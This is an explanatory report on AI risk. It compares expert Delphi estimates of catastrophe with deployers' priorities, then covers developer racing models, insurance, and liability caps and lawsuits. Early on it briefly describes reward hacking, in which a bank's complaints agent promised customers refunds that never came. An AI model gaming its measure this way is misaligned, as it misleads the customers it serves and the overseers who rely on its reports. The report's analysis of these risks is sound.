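Misalignment was also among the risks on which experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. One expected that by 2030 models could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and so carry out long cyberattacks on infrastructure. Others doubted that AI systems have goals of their own, and one attributed the harm to human values built into the model. This last objection is partly about what "misalignment" means. The study's definition includes reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. A system doesn't need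 goals of its own to do this. The bank's complaints agent did it when it promised refunds that never came.

One expert warned that misalignment too mild to cause a catastrophe could still cost billions if it affected many agents. Insurers fear this kind of correlated loss.

### What pragmatic mitigations would change

Experts then rated the risks again on the assumption that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell for these risks as follows:

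| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%, also stayed above 10%. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Competitive dynamics had the largest relative fall, at more than half. One expert thought that developers could ease competition with only a little coordination, for instance by forming a mutual insurance company and policing one another through it. The experts were less hopeful about power centralisation. One argued that the companies building AI are the best placed to profit from it, and that technical safeguards would do little to change this.

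Saeri and colleagues caution that the larger reductions need not mean that these risks are easier to fix. Efforts against them may already be under way, and a risk that starts at 21% can fall by more percentage points than one that starts at 8%. They also described the scenario in only one sentence to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. A participant who rated overreliance noted a shift of about five percentage points between the two scenarios for that risk and wondered how much bias leads people to suggest round numbers.

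The figures still suggest that experts do not expect cheap measures to be enough. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. The comparison with these frameworks is weaker if gradual financial losses make up much of the 10%.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

Experts rated, from one to five, how vulnerable each kind of actor is to each risk and how responsible it is for addressing that risk. For nearly all risks, users and members of the public affected by AI typically got four or five for vulnerability. Members of the public typically got only two or three for responsibility. Frontier developers got three or four for vulnerability but four or five for responsibility, as did governments and other governance actors.

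Experts placed deployers in the middle for both vulnerability and responsibility. They considered deployers less vulnerable than users and the public but more vulnerable than the companies that supply computing power and data, and gave them moderate to high responsibility for many risks. One expert gave the example of a biased lending system, writing that a bank that uses it is highly vulnerable but a person who is refused a loan is extremely vulnerable.

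The comments suggest that a deployer's responsibility depends on the risk. One expert with experience at a deployer called deployers primarily responsible for privacy, because they decide what data to collect, which supplier receives it and how long to keep it. Another pointed out that a firm can ignore a developer's safeguards against overreliance, even effective ones. A third said that call centres, rather than chatbot makers, should look after workers replaced by chatbots. But Saeri and colleagues argue that for dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment, anything deployers do would come too late or be too small to prevent the worst harms.

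The companies' own priorities resemble this division. They report far more work on privacy and accuracy than on national security, and the experts' reasoning implies that this is partly appropriate. Deployers are still responsible for monitoring their own agents' behaviour, since a bank can limit what an agent may do even if it cannot retrain the model.

The responsibility ratings are partly moral judgments, because a single score covered both duty and ability. An expert who thought a bank should prevent a harm, but that the bank lacked the skills to do so, had to compromise between the two. One participant rejected the high scores for governments, arguing that regulators are responsible for AI risks only in the sense that judges are responsible for crime.

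Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a deployer, funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's 188 authors work there. The conclusion that developers and governments should do most of the work of addressing AI risks suits the bank, but the funding probably did not produce it. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed or reported the data, and they based the categories of actors on American and Australian government standards. The experts also rated finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, alongside information and national security, which is an unfavourable finding for a bank.

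### Specialists and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes expertise. They acknowledge that people with a record of accurate predictions might have given better probabilities. Specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Each expert also rated only risks in fields they claimed to know, and those may be the risks that worry them most.

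Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine in ten experts gave a risk a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest gave it 90%, the average would be 13.5%. The risk would then be among the 18 at 10% or more, even though most of the panel thought a catastrophe unlikely.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate from the tournament, published in 2023, of roughly a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. They also cite estimates from such tournaments of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, so the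 upper estimate probably reflects the specialists' views.

Even 0.35% is about a sixtieth of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But someone could consistently accept both figures, because the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was one million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Saeri and colleagues also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, and cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. By that standard, a forecast of 2% agrees with one of 20%, though a government might reasonably respond to the two with quite different policies.

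Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Good forecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened, which works reasonably well for cybercrime. But no misaligned AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so forecasters have no past frequency to use, and their success on ordinary political or economic questions may not carry over. Specialists understand the technology better, but they may not be good at turning that understanding into probabilities.

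A different group of specialists rated each risk, which can distort the ranking. If experts on weapons are more pessimistic than experts on discrimination, weapons will rank higher even if the two risks are equally dangerous. It would matter little to the ranking if all the specialists overestimated their risks by the same factor, because the order would stay the same.

The question about top concerns partly avoids this problem, because every expert chose up to three risks from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so these five are well above chance, but fewer than a third of the panel chose even the top risk.

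Three of the five most severe risks are also among the five top concerns, which makes their high ranking more credible. But overreliance ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth by severity. Experts may have overestimated a risk outside their own field, or the severity scale may not capture all of the harm. Several levels of the scale depend on deaths, dollars or broken institutions, while one expert described overreliance as a gradual loss of human judgment that would be very hard to reverse.

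### False information and inaccuracy

False information appears to be a concern that experts and deployers share, since inaccuracy was the risk that McKinsey's respondents most often called relevant. The definitions overlap. Experts rated the risk that AI systems "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information" and so give people false beliefs, which includes an agent quoting last year's overdraft fee.

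But the experts' written reasons were mostly about harm to society. One expert cited scams that cost Australia about $10 billion a year, the damage from misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the possibility that a viral post about a trade deficit could lead to tariffs. Another wrote about false information that keeps authoritarian governments in power. Some of these examples involve deliberate deception, which the definition appears to exclude and the list covers in separate entries.

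Much of what companies call inaccuracy also falls under other headings in the Delphi study:

| What happens at the bank | Closest risk in the Delphi study |
|---|---|
| The agent tells a customer the wrong overdraft fee | False information |
| A lawyer files the agent's invented court cases without checking them | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| The agent works for ordinary accounts but fails on unusual ones | Lack of capability or robustness |
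| Criminals send customers a fake fee notice written with AI | Fraud and scams |

A company would probably record the first three as inaccuracy and the fourth as a cybersecurity problem. One expert treated lawyers' citing of invented cases as overreliance, and estimated that a single incident could easily cost $10,000. That loss would matter to a law firm, but it reaches only the second of the study's five levels.

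Experts ranked false information high, but they were thinking more about what happens when millions of people believe false things and no single company can correct them. Deployers worry mostly about errors in their own work, which they can find and correct one at a time. The high rank therefore does not show that experts share the deployers' main worry.

A better comparison would use the same list of risks for both groups. Thompson describes a review of how more than 150 companies respond to each of the 24 risks, based on about 13,000 public documents such as annual reports and AI policies. The review would show which of those risks companies say they are addressing, but it would miss unpublished work.

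## What each group stands to lose

Companies and experts could use the same list of risks, agree on how likely each one is, and still rank them differently, because the same event costs them different amounts. A firm's expected yearly loss from a risk is

p × min(s × L, A)

Here p is the probability of the event in a given year, L is the total loss to everyone, s is the firm's share of that loss, and A is the value of the firm's assets. The formula uses "min", the smaller of the two amounts, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. An expected loss is an average over many years, so a 50% yearly chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $1 million a year.

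### The same beliefs, different rankings

Suppose 1,000 deployers, including the bank, rent the same model from one developer, and everyone agrees about two risks. Each deployer has a 50% chance per year of an error that costs $2 million. The deployer bears 90% of that cost, and the developer and customers bear 5% each. There is also a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. Each deployer has $50 million in assets and would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage, or $100 million. The developer has $500 billion in assets and is legally liable for all of the damage.

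| | Expected yearly loss from errors | Expected yearly loss from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One deployer | $0.9 million | $0.5 million |
| The developer | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Society | $1 billion | $10 billion |

The bank's share of an error is $1.8 million, and half of that is $0.9 million. A catastrophe would do the bank $100 million of damage, but it has only $50 million to lose, and 1% of that is $0.5 million. Even if the developer divided its $500 billion among the victims, the bank would recover only half of the $100 million, and the other half would still take everything it has.

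The bank therefore ranks errors first, while the developer ranks catastrophe first by a hundred to one. The developer's ratio is higher than society's ten to one because it bears half the loss from the catastrophe but only a twentieth of the loss from errors.

The bank's ranking depends on the numbers assumed. If it had twice the assets, or thought the catastrophe twice as likely, it would expect to lose $1 million a year from catastrophe and would rank that first. The example shows that stakes alone can reverse a ranking, but not that they explain the surveys. An expected loss of half a million dollars a year would still belong in the bank's risk register, yet real deployers hardly mention catastrophe.

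### The insurer's worst year

If there is also a 1% yearly chance that a fault in the shared model costs each deployer $20 million, the bank expects to lose $0.2 million a year from such faults, less than from errors or from the catastrophe.

Suppose one insurer covers all 1,000 deployers for their own losses from errors and from the shared fault. On average, errors cost the insurer $900 million a year and the shared fault costs it $200 million. But if the errors are independent, claims will reach 550 in a year less than once in a thousand years, and 550 claims would cost the insurer just under $1 billion. The shared fault would cost it $20 billion in a single year. An insurer concerned about bankruptcy therefore ranks the shared fault first, although the bank ranks it last.

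An insurer may worry less about a trillion-dollar catastrophe because it can decline to cover one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

### Who can lower the risk

A firm's spending on a risk also depends on how much the money would lower the chance of harm. If a clerk who checks the agent's work cuts the bank's chance of an error from 50% to 25%, the bank saves $450,000 a year on average and should be willing to pay up to that amount for the clerk.

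The bank can do very little about the catastrophe, because it rents its model and can hardly change it. It could switch providers, but it is one customer among a thousand. Even if switching lowered the chance of catastrophe by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, that would be worth only $50 a year to the bank. This lack of influence probably explains more of the deployers' silence than the size of their losses does.

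The developer can change the model for everyone. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% would save the developer $500 million a year and society $1 billion. A safety measure that achieved this for $700 million a year would therefore be worth the cost to society but not to the developer.

Ordinary errors present a similar problem. If the developer halved every deployer's error rate, the deployers would together save $450 million a year, while the developer would save only $25 million. The developer has little reason to spend more than $25 million a year on the improvement unless its customers pay for it.

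Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled how far customers would pay for safety. One provider sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice. The firms bear all the costs of accidents. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over its fee. The firms can then add their own training. A safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge more for it, but the firms keep some of the gain. The provider may therefore spend less on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

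The competing firms generally spend more than that level. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which benefits the firm more than the industry. This fits the surveys, in which deployers work on inaccuracy more often than any other risk. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes.

Trout expects market pressure to do much less to prevent catastrophes than to reduce errors. Companies hesitate to use unreliable models for important work, so a developer whose model stopped inventing facts would win customers. But a developer that halved an already small chance of catastrophe would have little evidence of the improvement to show buyers.

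Trout cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question gave biased decisions as one example of such research, about the same share wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that work on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. The inference is plausible, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, not companies' spending. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

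### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm a court might hold it liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the effect of liability. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability. Such people engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care. For example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

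Once a loss exceeds a firm's assets, the firm has no further financial reason to avoid a larger one. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost the developer in the example no more than a $1 trillion one. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and proposes that governments charge developers in advance, according to the risk they create.

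Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, under which an injurer who took proper care is not liable. Suppose a court would accept the $700 million safety measure as proper care. The developer could buy it and owe nothing after a catastrophe, or refuse and face an expected loss of about $5 billion a year. It would buy the measure, even though doing so lowers the risk only slightly. This works only if courts can decide what proper care is, which is difficult when developers disagree about how to test their models.

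Judgment-proof firms also have less reason to buy insurance. If a person with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Governments can require insurance, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their clients are. AI insurers often can't observe this.

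Frontier developers cannot buy as much insurance as they might need, so OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits over AI, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. Trout tested a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid it, while many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion at the time. By September 2026 its valuation was $965 billion, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

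However, a developer's valuation overstates what victims could collect. Much of it reflects expected future profits, and a catastrophe caused by the developer's model could wipe those out, which would reduce A in the formula just when victims needed compensation.

Trout used to treat judgment-proofness, the inability to pay full damages, as the main flaw in developers' incentives, and was surprised to conclude that competition matters at least as much. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is an intuition, but formal models of competition support it.

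### The race between developers

Any damage from a catastrophe that the developer doesn't pay for is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. Smaller harms also create externalities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, for example, much of the harm falls on the victim.

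The formula leaves out the reward that competition adds for taking risks. Suppose the developer could release its next model early by skipping a round of safety tests. Skipping them would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, at an expected cost to the developer of $5 billion. It would also raise the developer's chance of winning a $200 billion market by ten percentage points, an expected gain of $20 billion. The developer's net expected gain would be $15 billion. Its rivals would lose much of what it gained, and society's expected loss from catastrophe would rise by $10 billion.

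*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this race. Three developers divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys all three developers' stakes, but the first to finish is more likely to win the commercial prize.

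When they race, the developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each developer's disregard for the danger it creates for the other two. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference.

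Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then made the contest in the model strong enough to produce that speed, so the model does not show that developers actually race this fast. It does describe what could drive them to such a speed and how much a common rule might change. It leaves out the harm to people outside the industry and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner.

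In the same model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all developers, because its rivals slow down only partly. This supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, although partial slowing is still better than none. In September 2026, Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

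A shared danger can also restrain rivals without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose risk of a common disaster grows as their technology gets further ahead of safety research. If the danger is great enough, the leading firm will wait for safety research to catch up, just to protect its own profits. If the danger is small, both firms race. In between, either outcome is possible, and secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In a related model from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), if trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes.

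Firms in these models know how dangerous their technology is, but real developers have to guess. A developer that underestimates the danger might race when the models predict it would wait.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a short, simplified race were more inclined to develop unsafely when they were behind. This result comes from an unplanned analysis, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test whether people would endanger others to catch up.

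### Warnings as advertising

Companies' stakes may also influence what they say publicly about risk. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that developers' warnings of extinction make their work seem supremely important, attract investment, and distract from the damage AI already does. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that such warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, because customers will assume that such a powerful technology can handle their office work. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the danger may also be real.

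Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. A later round of the survey by Grace and colleagues included 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Dario Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some employees have also made considerable sacrifices to leave developers and warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

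This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it does not refute Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still attract customers. It is less clear whether warnings help a developer overall. Harrison Rolfes, the analyst Morningstar interviewed, expects misbehaving models to bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployment and a loss of trust. Anthropic's prospectus lists the company's own public statements about risk as a legal danger. The charge of distraction is harder to test, because nobody knows what journalists and politicians would otherwise have discussed.

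### Warnings and favourable rules

Developers might also talk about danger in order to get rules that keep out competitors. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

A developer's motive for requesting a common speed limit is hard to identify, because in Gan's model the limit would raise the developers' joint payoff. A company that feared catastrophe and a company that wanted to restrain its rivals could both ask for one. Established companies could also use the model to argue against newcomers, since each developer races harder when there are more of them. But the model equally supports having every developer publish its research findings at once, which established companies would probably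 dislike. No developer could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit.

The details of the rules companies support are more revealing. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A developer that published a safety plan would be liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. For the developer in the example, such a law would cut the expected loss from catastrophe from $5 billion to almost nothing without changing the danger to society.

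OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping AI available to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, even though it would have protected Anthropic too, and supported another that would require safety plans and incident reports. Anthropic's position would be hard to explain if both companies only wanted to reduce their own liability, although Anthropic may also gain from a reputation for caution.

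### What deployers tell investors

Deployers face the opposite suspicion, that they play down AI risks to reassure their shareholders. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that companies often under-reported climate risk until regulators intervened. They also found that companies' statements about AI used the same vague, hypothetical language that other researchers had found in statements about cybersecurity.

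Yet companies readily mention AI. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 reported AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive", which suggests that lawyers may list too many risks rather than too few. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found that 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

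A company can name a risk without revealing how serious it is, so counting mentions isn't enough to compare how serious risks are. Fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to list too many possible harms and report too few harms that have occurred. Their silence about catastrophe can be explained without that fear, because knowing about a disaster that would hurt every company does little to help investors choose which shares to buy.

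### Who chooses to work on safety

People who already fear AI are more likely to look for jobs in AI safety, so their worry is partly why they joined a developer, not only a result of what they saw there. Alexander's evidence shows that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had his fears before the company existed, so its business did not create them. Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had chosen Anthropic for its reputation for safety.

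The survey by Grace and colleagues is a partial check, since most AI researchers probably did not choose their field out of fear. They may even be less worried than other people, because those who think a technology is deadly may refuse to work on it. Trout suspects that founders of AI companies tend to be overconfident, and that competition favours those who most underestimate the danger. A developer's safety staff could therefore overestimate a risk that its executives underestimate.

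Such differences in belief would widen the gap in expected losses that unequal stakes create. In the example, everyone put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1%, and the developer expected to lose 10,000 times as much as the bank did. If the developer believed the chance was 10% and the bank believed it was 0.1%, the developer would expect to lose $50 billion a year and the bank $50,000, a ratio of a million to one.

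## Who is liable when AI causes harm

The earlier example assumed that the deployer bore 90% of the cost of an error and the developer 5%. The actual shares depend on the contracts between the companies in the chain and on what courts and legislatures make those companies pay everyone else.

Nobody can sue an AI system, because it is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers who clarify how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in 2026. The law firm Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the task is to find the person or company in the chain that should bear responsibility, and that the contracts are the starting point in most disputes.

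### The developers' business terms

If the bank builds its agent directly on a frontier developer's model, it will usually accept the developer's standard terms. OpenAI's services agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the main terms of Google Cloud (2026), which sells Google's models to businesses, all contain a liability cap, which limits what one party must pay the other.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
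|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid for the service in the 12 months before the event |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities | Indemnities | Fraud, indemnities, infringing the other party's intellectual property |
| Customer's lost profits | Excluded, with some exceptions | Excluded | Excluded |
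| Promise that answers are accurate | None | None | None |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer must cover | Over its applications and content, and breaches of the agreement | Over its inputs, and breaches of the usage rules | Over its applications and data, and breaches of the usage rules |

Anthropic's cap applies even to negligence and to damage that Anthropic could have foreseen. OpenAI allows claims for indirect losses if it breaks its own security commitments, but its cap still applies. If intruders stole the bank's customer records because OpenAI broke those commitments, the bank could claim for indirect losses but collect no more than a year's fees, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent.

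OpenAI's only warranty, meaning a promise that the buyer can enforce in court, is that its services will work broadly as its documentation describes. Anthropic requires customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The bank would therefore have to tell people to check the overdraft fee its agent quotes, even though they probably asked the agent so they wouldn't have to look it up.

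The customer also bears responsibility for an agent's actions. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf, including making payments. Google Cloud's (2025) service terms, published in December, make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions and for judging whether the agent suits the task.

The caps have been stable. Google Cloud's change log, which runs to July 2026, lists no revision of its cap since October 2025, when Google extended the clause to its office software. According to ConductAtlas' record of changes, *Google Cloud Terms*, Google tightened its rules for customers in October 2026 by extending its usage restrictions to AI agents. The restrictions ban high-risk activities, which Google defines as those where a failure could be expected to cause death, injury, or damage to property or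 the environment.

### What the copyright indemnity leaves out

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover certain claims made against the other party. All three suppliers promise to defend paying customers against claims that their AI services infringe intellectual property, and they do not apply the cap to this promise. If a photographer sued the bank over a picture a model generated for an advertisement, the supplier would normally pay for the defence and any damages.

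The promise has several exceptions. None of the suppliers covers customers who knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing, and none covers trademark claims that arise from using the output in trade. OpenAI and Google also refuse cover to customers who ignored or switched off the supplier's filters. Anthropic excludes claims that a customer used a patented invention described in the output.

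Editing the output can also remove the protection. Anthropic withdraws cover only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes, but OpenAI excludes any output the customer has modified, and Google covers only unmodified output. Read literally, OpenAI's and Google's terms would leave the bank unprotected if its designer cropped the picture and added a slogan, even if the photographer's complaint had nothing to do with either change.

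The indemnity does not cover most other harms. CSIS lists death and injury, employment discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks, regulatory penalties and harm done by autonomous agents. Under Google's terms, an agent's actions do not count as output, so the indemnity for output does not apply to them.

The suppliers had good reasons to offer indemnity for copyright claims in particular. They chose the training data, so customers cannot judge the risk themselves, and fear of lawsuits could deter customers from buying. The first reason applies equally to bad behavior that a model learned in training, but the suppliers offer no indemnity for that.

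### Recovering a $5 million loss

Suppose the bank pays $200,000 a year for its agent, and the agent misreads a rule and sends refunds to thousands of people who are not owed any. The bank cannot recover $3 million of the refunds. It also spends $1.2 million correcting accounts and compensating customers, and loses $800,000 in profit when some of them leave. Its total loss is $5 million.

The standard terms exclude the lost profit. They might allow a claim for some or all of the other $4.2 million, but the cap limits it to $200,000, or 4% of the total loss. The bank would get that only if it could show the supplier was legally at fault. Since the supplier never promised accurate answers, the error alone may not prove fault, and the bank could recover nothing.

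The developer pays still less if the bank bought the agent from a software firm. Assume the firm pays the developer $50,000 of the bank's $200,000 to use the model, both contracts have the same kind of cap, and both claims succeed in full.

| | Most it can recover | Loss it keeps | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $200,000 from the software firm | $4,800,000 | 96% |
| Software firm | $50,000 from the developer | $150,000 | 3% |
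| Developer | Nothing | $50,000 | 1% |

The bank could claim the remaining $4.8 million on its own insurance, unless its policy excludes AI losses. Some insurers instead cover AI losses up to a sub-limit, which is lower than the policy's overall limit. With a sub-limit of $500,000, the bank would have to pay $4.3 million itself.

### Whether the caps are fair

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, concludes that AI suppliers' contracts "leave deployers shouldering most of the liability". CSIS also cites a December 2025 study of liability in the UK by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that most businesses face standard clauses that shift liability away from large model suppliers. Small and medium-sized firms in the middle of the supply chain end up with risks that neither the developer nor the largest deployers will accept.

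Large companies can usually negotiate better terms than small ones, but CSIS reports that even large companies often accept conditions from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. Only a handful of companies sell frontier models, and a buyer that rejects their terms has to go without one.

The caps have a reasonable defence. As CSIS acknowledges, a developer that cannot estimate its own legal exposure can hardly take on its customers' exposure too. The law firm Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* adds that the provider of an off-the-shelf system probably doesn't know what each customer will use it for. One customer might use a model to summarise meetings and another to approve mortgages, and both might pay the same fee. The second customer chose the more dangerous use and can add a human check.

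That argument works well for mistakes that depend on how a customer uses the model. For example, only the bank can keep its price list up to date. The argument is weaker for faults that arise in training, which the bank can neither see nor repair. The standard caps are the same for both kinds of fault, so the most the developer can owe is no higher for a fault that only it could have prevented.

Courts can sometimes overturn such clauses. In English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and most other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable. Farrer & Co nonetheless expects customers to find an AI supplier's standard terms hard to challenge.

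### People with no contract

A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. If a bank's AI agent wrongly reverses a payment to a shopkeeper, the developer's cap cannot limit the shopkeeper's claim, because the shopkeeper never agreed to the developer's terms.

Without a contract, the shopkeeper would probably have to prove negligence. The law firm Ashurst explains that a court would first ask whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, and how careful the defendant had to be. The victim must then show that the defendant fell short of that standard and that this caused the loss. Proving this is hard when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did, or when no human was involved in the decision. The shopkeeper would also struggle because English courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses between strangers.

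Defamation law also has gaps. A British website operator can sometimes avoid liability for a defamatory statement if the person complaining can sue whoever posted it. Shoosmiths, another law firm commenting on the taskforce's statement, asks in *New tech old law part 2* who, if anyone, would count as the poster when an AI system wrote the words.

The deployer may have to pay even when the successful claim is against the developer. OpenAI and Google require customers to cover outsiders' claims over applications the customers build, and the cap does not limit what the customer owes. If the shopkeeper won $1 million from OpenAI because of an agent the bank had built, OpenAI could demand the money from the bank. Anthropic's clause covers only some claims over a customer's application.

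A customer can reimburse a developer only up to the value of its own assets, and a right to reimbursement from a terrorist who misused a model would be worth almost nothing. Contracts therefore protect developers well against ordinary losses but poorly against catastrophic ones.

### Claims against deployers and software suppliers

The best-known case against a deployer began in 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to give the discount. It later argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

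In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a bank whose AI agent quotes last year's overdraft fee. A California law passed since then, in force since January 2026, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

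*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier is liable to people who are not its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and alleges that the software screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Workday supplies the software and the employers deploy it, although CSIS calls Workday a deployer.

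In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed Mobley's case against Workday to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by taking over part of their hiring decisions. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If Mobley wins, a supplier could owe damages to a very large number of applicants with whom it has no contract, and the liability caps in its contracts with employers would not limit those applicants' claims.

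### Claims against developers

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in a California state court. Their son had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the product was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that the boy broke its rules for using ChatGPT. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, four of them over deaths.

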